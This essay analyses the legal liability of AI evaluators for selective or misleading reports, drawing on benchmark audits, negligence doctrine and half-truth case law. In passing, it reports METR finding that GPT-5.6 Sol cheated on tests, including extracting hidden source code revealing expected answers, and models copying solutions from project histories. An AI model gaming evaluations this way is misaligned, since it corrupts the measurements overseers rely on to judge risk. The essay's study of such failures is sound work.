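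Some advice works for one kind of test but not for another. Evaluators can easily keep adjusting a setup until it does well on the questions they report. To prevent this, the International Network recommends using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping 20% to 30% for the final result. This works well with 2,000 multiple-choice questions. With 20 simulated networks, it would leave the testing firm about five for the final test, and five failures in five attempts are consistent with a true success rate as high as 45% (1 − 0.05^(1/5)). The International Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and an expert witness who presented them as a requirement would be misusing them.

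The International Network also leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice, and what evaluators with little money should do first. According to UK AISI, France's evaluation institute recommends starting with what matters to the decision. The testing firm could cite this uncertainty to defend stopping at 20 attempts. But the hospital group needed to know whether a persistent attacker could use the model to break in, so even an evaluator with little money should probably have made repeated attempts a high priority.

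Conflicts of interest get little attention in written guidance. SecureBio takes money from some companies to cover its costs, while METR takes none for its risk assessments, but both disclose the support they get. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) was still inviting experts in June to advise on how much independence outside evaluators should have.

### Results that evaluators don't publish

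Almost none of the guidance deals directly with withheld results. The evaluator in the earlier example ran a test ten times and published only the lowest score, 17%, when the release threshold was 18%. Had it followed the International Network's guidance, it would have labeled each log as a debugging, development or final run and recorded the setups it discarded, so an investigator could later find the other nine runs. But it would have had no duty to publish them, and it could have decided which run was "final" after seeing the scores.

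Preregistration would make this much harder. An evaluator who preregisters a test writes down the plan, including the number of runs, before seeing any results. The International Network's glossary describes preregistration as best practice, but none of the steps in the main text includes it.

OpenAI asks evaluators to report the number of attempts and retries, and to explain which apparent successes they disqualified. Readers can use this to judge the published run. But the attempts are part of that run's budget, so an evaluator could report them accurately without mentioning the other nine runs.

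AEF-1 comes closest to a rule. In applying it, SecureBio discloses which evaluations it ran and their results, which should prevent it from publishing one run of ten as if it were the only one. Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication so that they can identify confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio removes anything, it tells readers whether the removal materially affects its conclusions.

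SecureBio reportedly needs Anthropic's permission to publish, which is hard to reconcile with a public rule against redaction. A developer with that power can block a whole report instead of redacting a bad result. OpenAI also reviews and approves what its outside assessors publish, and its playbook doesn't discuss this. These arrangements don't prove that either developer has suppressed anything, but a public rule against redaction gives readers little protection unless the evaluator's contract also lets it publish.

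Evaluators have good reasons to withhold some material. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* supports "selective disclosure". UK AISI explains that this means withholding details such as biological or cyber datasets and methods for getting past safeguards. Evaluators rarely need to withhold the scores as well. The governments involved haven't agreed on what should be withheld, and UK AISI lists what evaluators should share as an open question.

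### How ISAE 3000 separates criteria, evidence and conclusion

Accountants have an established way to separate a test result from the judgement it supports. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board publishes the International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (ISAE 3000), which covers assurance work on subjects other than past financial information, such as a company's carbon emissions. It applies to accountants and others who claim to follow it, so an AI evaluator need not follow it unless a contract or regulator requires it.

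Under ISAE 3000, an assurer can accept work only if there are suitable criteria for judging the subject. The criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and they must be available to readers. The completeness requirement bears directly on misleading reports, because criteria are incomplete if they leave out something that would probably affect readers' decisions.

The assurer then gathers evidence, compares it with the criteria and gives a conclusion. With *reasonable assurance*, it states a positive opinion that the subject meets the criteria. *Limited assurance* takes less work, and the assurer typically reports only that nothing came to its attention to suggest a problem. If the evidence is insufficient, the assurer must qualify the conclusion or decline to give one.

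Suppose the testing firm and the developer had agreed before testing that the model, with stated tools and a stated budget, must succeed on fewer than 5% of attempts against small-office networks. Even if every attempt failed, the firm would need 59 independent attempts to bring the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate below 5%, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049. Its 20 failed attempts would be far too few to conclude that the model met the criterion. Without an agreed criterion, the firm could decide what counted as reassuring after seeing the results.

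Capability tests often lack agreed criteria, partly because developers tend to define dangerous abilities in words rather than as test scores. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model "substantially assisting" with the development of weapons, but experts haven't agreed what benchmark score would count as substantial. A criterion about ability also has to specify the attacker's skill, tools and budget. Criteria that work in one field may not work in another. NIST's August 2026 draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, starts from the observation that requirements and evaluation methods can differ greatly between uses of AI.

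ISAE 3000 allows criteria developed for a single engagement, provided they are suitable and the report includes a warning if they serve only a special purpose. AI evaluators could use such criteria too, but a developer paying for a test has an incentive to ask for easy ones. For example, "no successes in one attempt per network" would be clear and easy to check but badly incomplete for a buyer worried about persistent attackers.

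Accountants have a more limited option, under a separate standard for agreed-upon procedures. They carry out checks that the client has specified and report what they found, without an overall conclusion. An AI evaluator without agreed criteria could do useful work this way, reporting findings such as "no successes in 20 single attempts", as long as nobody adds a broader conclusion when summarising the findings in a system card.

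### What a court could treat as accepted practice

By October 2026, a court could fairly expect an evaluator to identify the model and settings it tested, describe the harness and the effort it made, state the main limitations and avoid conclusions that the test can't support. Government institutes, developers and independent evaluators recommend most of this in similar terms, and doing it takes little extra work. Support for reporting error bars is almost as strong. A court could also expect evaluators to keep their logs and check that a test works before relying on it, because the reasons for both are clear without much guidance.

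STREAM clearly didn't describe normal practice in spring 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed et al., 2025) found large gaps in three developers' reports, even though these were among the most detailed of their time. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable STREAM criteria on one biology test, but only 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. A defendant could cite those reports to show that leading developers disclosed less than STREAM asks for, though that wouldn't prove that they disclosed enough.

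Much of the more specific advice is still one organisation's recommendation. Examples include the International Network's percentages for dividing up questions, OpenAI's request that evaluators use Codex, and SecureBio's practice of keeping a set of tasks that it shares with nobody. A competent evaluator could have good reasons to do things differently.

The rule that developers can't remove unfavourable findings matters more to readers than any of these, but only one group of evaluators supports it, and some developers' power to approve publication undermines it. A court couldn't accurately call it accepted practice across the field. The court would have a better basis for applying the rule to an evaluator that has publicly adopted AEF-1, because readers may have trusted the report partly because of that adoption.

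## New benchmarks that have no settled practice behind them

The testing firm in the running example built its 20 simulated networks for this one job, so no other evaluator has used them. The peer-opinion test from *Bolam* is hard to apply here, because no peers can say from experience whether these networks predict real break-ins. If a court read the test strictly, anyone who tried a new method would be negligent until colleagues adopted it, but on a loose reading the firm could do almost anything, because no peers have rejected its method either.

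Evaluators use the same terms for different measurements, which makes their practice look more settled than it is. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, found that "safety score" can mean a strict check for leaks in one benchmark and a weighted measure of medical safety in another. Some attack success rates count every successful attack, while others count each strategy only once.

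In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) note that the field has no established norms for revising or retiring a benchmark. They interviewed five people who develop safety benchmarks. Those working in industry said they relied on internal tests, user logs and user feedback for real decisions, not on published benchmarks. Five people are too few to represent the field, but if they are typical, even a well-known benchmark may have few experienced users who could testify about it.

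### How courts treat untried methods

English courts have faced this problem in medicine. In *Simms v An NHS Trust* (2002), the High Court had to decide whether doctors could give an experimental drug to two patients with variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease. The judge weighed the patients' prospects with and without the drug and their families' views, and allowed the treatment because it might help and there was no alternative. According to *Simms v Simms and another*, a headnote published by the barristers' chambers 4PB, she added that the *Bolam* test shouldn't hold back medical progress, since nobody would attempt innovative work if they had to satisfy the test fully first.

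This remark is of limited help to evaluators, because nobody in *Simms* was suing for negligence and the patients had no other hope. The hospital group in the running example could have waited or paid for a second test. *Simms* supports letting evaluators try new methods, but it does little to justify drawing firm conclusions from the results.

Lawyers in New South Wales disputed for years whether section 5O of the Civil Liability Act, the state's version of the peer-opinion test, protects only existing practices. If it did, nobody using a new method could rely on it. *The standard of care test revisited* describes how the state's Court of Appeal settled the dispute in *Dean v Pope* (2022). Lawyers generally read the decision to mean that a professional doesn't need to show an established practice and can win if peers widely accept that the conduct was competent in the circumstances.

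American federal courts meet new methods when deciding which expert evidence a jury may hear. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families blamed an anti-nausea drug for their children's birth defects, and their experts had reanalysed earlier studies in ways that other scientists didn't generally accept. The Supreme Court held that evidence doesn't need general acceptance to be admissible. Judges should consider several factors, none of them decisive:

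- whether anyone can test the method, and has
- whether other experts have reviewed it
- its known or potential error rate, and any standards that control its use
- how widely specialists accept it

*Daubert* is about whether evidence is admissible, so using its factors to judge whether someone took reasonable care extends them to a different question. But the case shows that a court can assess a method with few users by looking at how its author checked it.

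### A standard of process

These cases suggest that a court could assess a new benchmark by the process behind its method instead of by how many people use it. An expert who has never seen the firm's 20 networks can still judge whether the firm took sensible steps to check them. A professional hacker could say whether the networks are realistic, and a statistician could say how much 20 failures prove.

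No court appears to have adopted such a standard for AI evaluators. The version below is an inference from the cases above and from research on benchmarks.

| Step | What the testing firm would do | Closest legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Define the construct | State what counts as an intrusion, by what kind of attacker, into what kind of network | *Daubert*: nobody can test a vague claim |
| Check the items | Confirm that someone can break into each network and that the scoring recognises every valid way in | *Daubert*: testing and review |
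| Get a human baseline | Have people attempt the same networks with the same tools and time | *Daubert*: testing |
| Look for contamination | Check whether the networks or their solutions are online, where the model could have learned them in training | *Daubert*: testing |
| State the error | Report the uncertainty from chance and an estimate of how many items are faulty | *Daubert*: error rate |
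| Disclose that the method is new | Tell readers that nobody else has used these networks | *Daubert*: acceptance, or the lack of it |
| Correct it | Tell known readers about any fault and rescore the results | The duty to act on warning signs in the breast-implant litigation |

Defining the construct can be hard. One of Li and colleagues' interviewees, who worked on a mental-health benchmark, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. HarmBench tests whether models decline harmful requests, and *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines whether there is a single tendency to refuse such requests and whether it alone drives the scores. If not, a higher score has no single meaning. The firm's test has a similar problem, since breaking into a network requires finding a weakness, stealing a password and moving between machines, and a model may be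 good at only one of these.

The item check has to cover the scoring as well as the tasks. The checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes the two. In an example from *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a program scores answers to "What is the capital of France?" by looking for the word "Paris". It will mark "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" as correct every time. Because the scoring is consistent, repeating the test would never reveal the fault.

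Tasks can also stop working. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) traced 4.7% of the failures it recorded to broken tasks, including some that depended on search engines that no longer worked. It recommends that benchmark authors attempt a sample of tasks before release and report how often the scoring rejects correct solutions.

### How few benchmarks take these steps

A court couldn't call this process customary. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence that the test measured what it claimed to, 32% compared models with a human baseline, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

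The reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The sample also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Still, the pattern is clear enough for an evaluator who skipped the human baseline to say truthfully that most published authors do the same.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known risks, 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass rates, and only 34% specified the risks they didn't cover. The last of these gaps would be easy to fix, since describing the uncovered risks takes one paragraph.

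Yu and colleagues also suggest weighting results by how common each kind of request is in real use. A model might refuse two kinds of harmful request equally often but cause more harm with the more common kind. Their example contains an error. For violence and extremism, it lists a refusal rate of 80.6% and a prevalence of 0.79%, which by their formula gives 0.15% (0.194 × 0.0079), but the table gives 1.15%. The prevalence figures for violence and sexual content seem to have been swapped. Careful experts make this sort of mistake, and a second person can find it quickly by redoing the calculation.

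### What audits found in three benchmarks

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real software faults from 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given a description of each fault and writes a fix, which must pass hidden tests. OpenAI considered some of the problems unfair, so in 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each. The result was a set of 500 problems called SWE-bench Verified.

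In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Some hidden tests required details that could not be worked out from the problem description. One required a specific function name that the description did not mention. Another problem had tests for three issues but described only one.

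The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or about 16%, are therefore faulty, and the 362 unaudited problems may contain more. A model that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would score at most about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

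Contamination made the scores even harder to interpret. For some tasks, every model OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem text. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included details from the software's release notes.

Faulty tasks could reverse the result of a safety test. In the earlier example, the release threshold was 18% and the model's true success rate was 20%. If 16% of the tasks reject every correct solution, the measured rate will average 16.8% (0.2 × 0.84), which is below the threshold, and the developer will release the model. Running 4,000 attempts instead of 400 would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer.

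OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the whole set. Separately, human reviewers judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%, with five engineers reviewing each task. OpenAI estimated the true rate at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

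The top-scoring model passed 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks were broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. This is possible because some tests accepted incomplete fixes, and models could also cheat. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

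FrontierMath had an even higher error rate. When it launched in November 2024, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) said in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gave the original estimate as 7% and assumed 10% to be conservative. An AI-assisted review later flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

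In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 of 350 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called the errors "small but critical" and reported that models ranked in a similar order on the new version but all scored higher. The old version had therefore understated what models could do, which is the dangerous kind of error for a safety test.

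The second reviewers probably missed most of the errors, though the benchmark grew after 2024 and its original error rate may have been different. Bad luck in sampling can't explain the gap between 5% and 42%. If 42% of the problems were wrong and the reviewers had caught every error, even a sample of 20 would have turned up at most one error only about 3 times in 10,000. The 5% figure was the rate at which a second mathematician noticed a mistake, so an evaluator who states an error rate should also say how they looked for errors.

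### Whether these errors show carelessness

A court would have to judge the authors by what they could reasonably have known and done at the time, even if an error rate of 42% sounds damning. This is difficult for anyone who has read the audit, because people who know how something turned out tend to think it was obvious all along. The auditors also had better tools. OpenAI says AI models can now find flaws that were previously too expensive or impractical to find at scale. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, since its own earlier review missed many flaws, but the history of FrontierMath supports the claim.

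Epoch has a fairly good defence. It had experts review every problem, checked a random sample again, published the error rate it found and offered rewards for finding errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* also carried a notice about the flagged errors on 11 May, a month before the corrected version came out and before human reviewers had finished. Epoch's 10% figure from 2025 turned out to be far too low, but Epoch had presented it as an assumption.

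SWE-bench Verified is a closer case. Three reviewers per problem is a lot, and OpenAI built the set to remove unfair problems. But some of the faults could be found without AI. Anyone who compared the hidden tests with the description could have noticed that the tests required a function name that the description didn't mention. A claimant could fairly call the review of that problem careless. Showing that the whole project was careless would be harder, since even careful reviewers will miss some faults in 1,699 problems.

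OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro is the hardest to defend. By February 2026, OpenAI knew that tests from real software projects often reject correct fixes, because it had just published an audit explaining why. SWE-bench Pro also takes its tasks from real software projects. OpenAI cited evidence that contamination was rarer in SWE-bench Pro, but reported no similar audit of its tests.

The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared a day later. Someone in that discussion reported auditing the full set, finding 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable, and getting no reply after raising this with the maintainers. In its favour, OpenAI had said that SWE-bench Pro wasn't perfect, and it published its own audit and retraction by July. Hindsight matters less here because the risk was already known.

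These audits also raise the standard for future benchmarks. An evaluator who releases a large benchmark in 2027 without any AI-assisted check would be in much the same position as the tugboat owners who sailed without radios, because the check is available and leading organisations have publicly shown how much it can find.

### METR's three answers for one model

Careful evaluators can still end up without a reliable number. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of the tasks the model completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. But METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task didn't allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the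 expected answer.

No settled practice tells evaluators how to score such a model, so METR calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

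All three ways of handling cheating have a serious weakness. Counting it as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

*ASSERT* (2026) proposes a method for auditing AI systems that includes checking whether a reported rate would hold up under other reasonable ways of measuring the same thing. METR's estimate didn't hold up, since the highest figure was more than 20 times the lowest. METR published all three figures and said it considered none of them robust measurements. It could have followed its standard method and reported only 11.3 hours with the confidence interval. Every number would have been correct, but readers would not have known how much the result depended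 on one scoring decision.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Readers can't independently check a developer's private scores, so this evidence is weaker than a successful test would have been, but METR did tell readers what it based its conclusion on.

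METR also disclosed that OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post. It said the review hadn't changed its conclusions, but warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. A hospital group that read all this and still treated 11.3 hours as a firm limit would struggle to show that METR had misled it.

### Whether the standard would deter new tests

The most serious objection to a process standard is that it could stop people from making new tests, because checking them is expensive. OpenAI had five engineers review each of 286 tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews. If each review took an hour and cost $100, the total would be $143,000, more than many university groups could spend. Li and colleagues' interviewee on mental health described repeated group discussions and several rounds of labelling that were extremely hard to fit around the experts' schedules. If only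 developers could afford to meet the standard, they would write most of the tests for their own products.

A small check takes much less work and is still useful. Suppose 16% of a benchmark's tasks are faulty and an evaluator carefully checks 30 of them at random. If the evaluator recognises every fault, they have about a 99.5% chance of finding at least one. If they notice only one fault in eight, the chance falls to about 45%. Finding even one fault is a reason to check more tasks or weaken the conclusion. Since finding none proves little, the evaluator should report how many tasks they checked.

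The standard also wouldn't apply to most researchers who publish free academic benchmarks, because they usually owe later buyers no duty of care. It would mostly affect evaluators who use a benchmark to tell a particular reader that a model is safe. The testing firm did this for a fee, using networks it had built itself.

A court could also accept good reasons for skipping a step. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to satisfy their whole checklist, and suggest that benchmark authors publish the completed checklist with an explanation for each item they skipped. Under a similar rule, a researcher who writes that nobody has yet checked the scoring against human judgement would face little legal risk, far less than a firm that skipped the same check and declared the model safe.

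Evaluators who disclose their errors might still be worse off than those who never look for them. A claimant could quote the 42% error rate that Epoch published, but would have no such number for a benchmark whose author never audited it. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence partly addresses this problem, because it generally bars a claimant from using a later repair to prove earlier negligence. The rule should cover a corrected version of a benchmark, but it may not cover the audit that found the errors. Courts could reduce the problem by counting a failure to check more heavily against an author than a published error rate.

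If a new danger appears days before a release and there is no time to validate a test for it, a crude test may be better than none. An evaluator could run one under this standard, as long as it described the test as crude and didn't conclude from a low score that the danger was absent.

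## Whether the law reaches omissions and misleading framing

If an evaluator runs a crude test and doesn't disclose that it is crude, the report can mislead readers even if every sentence in it is true. Common-law countries impose no general duty to volunteer information. But *Doing Things With Half-Truths* (Azmat, 2025) explains that people who choose to share information must also share whatever would stop it from misleading. An evaluator's liability for an omission therefore depends largely on what the report includes.

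### Half-truths and pure omissions

Under section 529 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a statement that is true as far as it goes is fraudulent if the speaker knows or believes that it is materially misleading because of what it leaves out. Langevoort's *Half-truths* discusses the *Restatement*'s example of a landowner who tells a buyer that the city plans two streets, which might take a small part of the land, but doesn't mention a third that would do much more damage. Langevoort sees almost no reason to volunteer only the two streets except to stop the buyer worrying. He argues that courts should ask how much candour people can reasonably expect from a particular speaker. Readers expect far more from an evaluator, whose job is to tell them what a test found, than from a hostile witness.

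Section 551 covers silence. One party to a business transaction must take reasonable care to tell the other certain things before the deal closes, including:

- facts that the party knows are necessary to stop its own partial statement from misleading
- later information that the party knows has made an earlier statement untrue or misleading
- facts basic to the deal, if the party knows that the other is mistaken about them and would reasonably expect to hear them

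In *Ollerman v. O'Rourke Co., Inc* (1980), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let a buyer sue for intentional misrepresentation even though the seller had said nothing about the defect. Roy Ollerman paid a property company $12,600 for a vacant lot. While digging foundations for a house, he uncapped a hidden well, and he claimed more than $13,000 in extra costs. The court allowed the claim because he alleged that the company, a professional seller, knew about the well and that he couldn't readily have discovered it.

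This rule fits a developer better than an evaluator. If the developer in the running example shows the hospital group the testing firm's report, then learns before the sale that a wrong setting had blocked the model's network scanner, it has to tell the group. But the testing firm isn't a party to that sale, so section 551 gives the hospital group little basis for a claim against the firm.

The hospital group might instead sue under section 552, the rule on careless information supplied for business. That section requires false information, but a half-truth is literally accurate. Biggs (2011), writing about New Zealand law, argues that the omission, whether innocent or fraudulent, makes the statement itself false. If an American court agreed, a careless half-truth would be a careless misstatement. Some California appeal courts, however, have held that negligent misrepresentation requires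 a positive assertion, which makes it harder to sue over what a report only implied. A claimant who can prove that the evaluator knew the report was misleading is therefore in a much stronger position.

### Macquarie and Omnicare

The two leading recent decisions on omissions are US securities cases. They apply to an AI evaluation report only if it becomes part of what a company tells investors, but courts could extend their reasoning to other reports by analogy.

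The U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation v. Moab Partners, L.P.*, decided in April 2024, concerned a company whose terminals stored a fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016 a United Nations body capped the sulphur in shipping fuel at 0.5% from 2020. The company didn't discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its share price fell by about 41%. An investor argued that a separate regulation had required the company to disclose the trend.

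The court held that investors can't sue over a pure omission under Rule 10b-5(b), part of the main US rule against securities fraud, even if another regulation required the disclosure. A pure omission is silence in circumstances that give it no particular meaning. In the court's comparison, a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake has made a pure omission, while one who tells them he had dessert has told a half-truth. The court expressly left open how to decide when a statement is misleading as a half-truth, so the case is less help with reports where that is hard to judge.

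It also noted that Congress can go further. Section 11 of the Securities Act makes companies liable for leaving out facts that the law requires in share-offering documents, even if the omission makes nothing else misleading.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) is closer to the situation of evaluation reports because it concerns opinions. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing-home residents, told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued Omnicare over alleged kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued too. The court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong.

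An opinion can still mislead by omission, because it may imply something about how the speaker reached it. The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) gave the example of a company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without consulting a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice. Investors would expect the belief to rest on a real legal inquiry and to fit what the company knew. But the company wouldn't have to mention that one junior lawyer had doubts if six senior ones had approved the practice. Readers must also take hedges, disclaimers and the customs of the industry into account. A claimant has to identify a specific omitted fact about the basis for the opinion. The court sent the case back without deciding whether Omnicare, the company being sued, had misled anyone.

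A detailed opinion implies more checking than a vague one. In the court's example, a chief executive who says "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" seems to have checked more carefully than one who says they believe there is enough stock. By the same reasoning, a report that gives a model's success rate as 4.3% implies a more careful measurement than one that calls success rare.

Justice Scalia agreed with the result but called the majority's treatment of opinions "almost the opposite of the common-law rule", according to Courthouse News. The majority replied that under the common law, too, an opinion implies more when the speaker has special knowledge. It cited *Smith v Land and House Property*, an English case from 1884 in which a seller described a tenant as "most desirable" although the tenant was behind with his rent. The English court treated the description as an implied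 claim that the seller knew facts that justified it.

The majority's account of what readers infer from an expert's opinion applies well to evaluators, because they usually have special knowledge. Its rule on fault doesn't apply to them, because that rule comes from section 11, which makes companies liable even for innocent omissions. Someone suing an evaluator under common law would have to prove carelessness or fraud.

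Securities cases may also be a poor guide to when a factual statement is a half-truth. Azmat argues that federal securities law identifies half-truths too mechanically, while the common law is broader and more flexible. Langevoort found that courts seemed more willing to dismiss half-truth claims in securities cases than in common-law ones, and considered this partly justified because companies often speak for reasons unrelated to investors. Courts might be similarly lenient about a new model's system card if an investor sues, but less so if the claimant is a customer the card was written to reassure.

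According to *Sixth Circuit Clarifies When ‘Half Truths’ Are Actionable* (2026), a federal appeals court added another limit in January 2026 when it rejected a claim because the statement and the missing information were at different "levels of generality". By analogy, a developer that writes "we take safety seriously" but leaves out one bad test result probably hasn't told a half-truth, while one that gives three good results on the same test and leaves out the bad one probably has.

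The half-truth rule also applies outside securities law. In *Escobar* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to a health-care company that billed the government using codes for specific counselling services. By billing this way, the company represented that it had provided those services, so the bills could be misleading if they didn't disclose that it had failed to meet basic requirements. An evaluator that charges a federal agency for a "network intrusion test" might similarly imply that the model had working tools. But the statute in *Escobar* requires knowledge or recklessness, so an ordinary mistake wouldn't be enough for liability.

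### Three sentences an evaluator might write

Suppose the testing firm writes "We found no dangerous capability" after its 20 failed attempts, but a wrong setting had blocked the scanner and no attack could have worked. The statement is true but badly misleading, because a reasonable reader would infer that the search had a fair chance of finding such a capability.

The size of the gap shows whether it is material. Suppose, as before, that a reader sees a 20% chance that the model can break into each network on 10% of attempts, and an 80% chance that it can't break in at all. Twenty real failures should lower the reader's estimate that the model can break in to about 3% (0.024 ÷ 0.824). Twenty failures with a blocked scanner are no evidence, so the estimate should stay at 20%. A buyer would clearly want to know that the risk was about seven times as high as the report suggested.

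If the firm knew about the scanner and meant readers to rely on the report, it committed fraud under section 529. If nobody opened the logs, the firm was merely careless, and the hospital group would have to sue under section 552, which more strictly limits who can sue. The firm wouldn't have to report every doubt among its staff. As with Omnicare's junior lawyer, leaving out one tester's hunch that the networks were too hard wouldn't make the conclusion misleading if the others had good reasons to disagree.

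In the earlier example, the evaluator reported that "the model scored 17%," which was the lowest of ten runs and just under the release threshold of 18%. Readers would take the figure as the evaluator's best evidence, or at least as a typical result. Reporting it alone is much like mentioning only two of three planned streets, because the omitted facts concern the same question as the published one.

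The omission is also material because it affects whether the developer may release the model. A reader who knew only that the model had succeeded in 17% of 400 attempts could reasonably estimate a chance of about 30% that its true success rate was above the threshold. With all ten runs, which averaged 20%, that chance rises above 99.9%.

Section 529 requires that the evaluator knew or believed that leaving out the other nine runs was misleading. Knowing about the runs, as the evaluator obviously did, isn't enough. Someone who sincerely regarded them as faulty trial runs hasn't committed fraud, though a court might doubt that an evaluator who kept only the passing result was sincere. Section 552 could still apply if a careful evaluator would have seen that the omission was misleading.

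Under *Omnicare*, custom matters only because it affects what a reasonable reader expects. An evaluator could argue that everyone in the field publishes a chosen run and that readers know it, but a habit known only to evaluators wouldn't help against the hospital group. The evaluator could solve the problem by writing "the lowest of ten runs scored 17%", although few would then want to publish that figure without the average.

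Suppose the testing firm never tested biology because nobody asked it to, and its report on network intrusion doesn't mention biology. A reasonable reader would infer nothing about biology from the report. The gap might matter a great deal to a buyer who runs a laboratory, but materiality alone doesn't create a duty to speak. This is a pure omission, and under *Macquarie*'s reasoning it wouldn't matter whether the firm was careless or acted deliberately.

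Silence about a test can still be misleading in the context of the rest of the report. If the firm called its report a "full safety evaluation", or concluded that the model was safe to release, readers could fairly assume that it had tested for the main known dangers. The missing test would then make the title or the conclusion a half-truth. The firm would know that it hadn't run the test, so the dispute would be about whether it realised what readers would assume. The firm could remove the risk with almost no effort by listing the dangers it didn't test for.

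Much the same is true of undisclosed funding. If a benchmark paper thanks a charity but leaves out the AI company that paid for most of the work, the acknowledgment is a half-truth about the paper's independence, whereas a paper that doesn't mention funding at all is merely silent.

### Statutes on what developers say

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. It also forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A misleading report about break-ins at small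 offices would probably fall outside the ban.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* exempts a statement from the ban if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A sincere but careless statement can therefore break the law, so the state doesn't need to prove a lie. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill shows that legislators added this exception late and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The California Legislature applied the penalty only to large developers, so a smaller one could break the ban without facing this fine. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* notes that the state's attorney general enforces the Act and that the penalty for each violation depends on its severity.

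The ban covers developers' statements and doesn't mention evaluators. A developer that repeats an outside evaluator's conclusion in a system card makes its own statement, but it could argue that it reasonably trusted an apparently careful expert. A misleading outside report could therefore protect the developer, while the evaluator who wrote it faces no penalty under the Act.

A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that companies can avoid the ban by not talking about catastrophic risk. This criticism is fair for interviews and blog posts but weaker for new models, because large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Leaving out a bad result could break that rule even if nothing else in the document misled anyone, much as under section 11 of the Securities Act. But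 the rule covers only assessments that the developer carried out under its own framework, so a developer that promises fewer tests has less to report.

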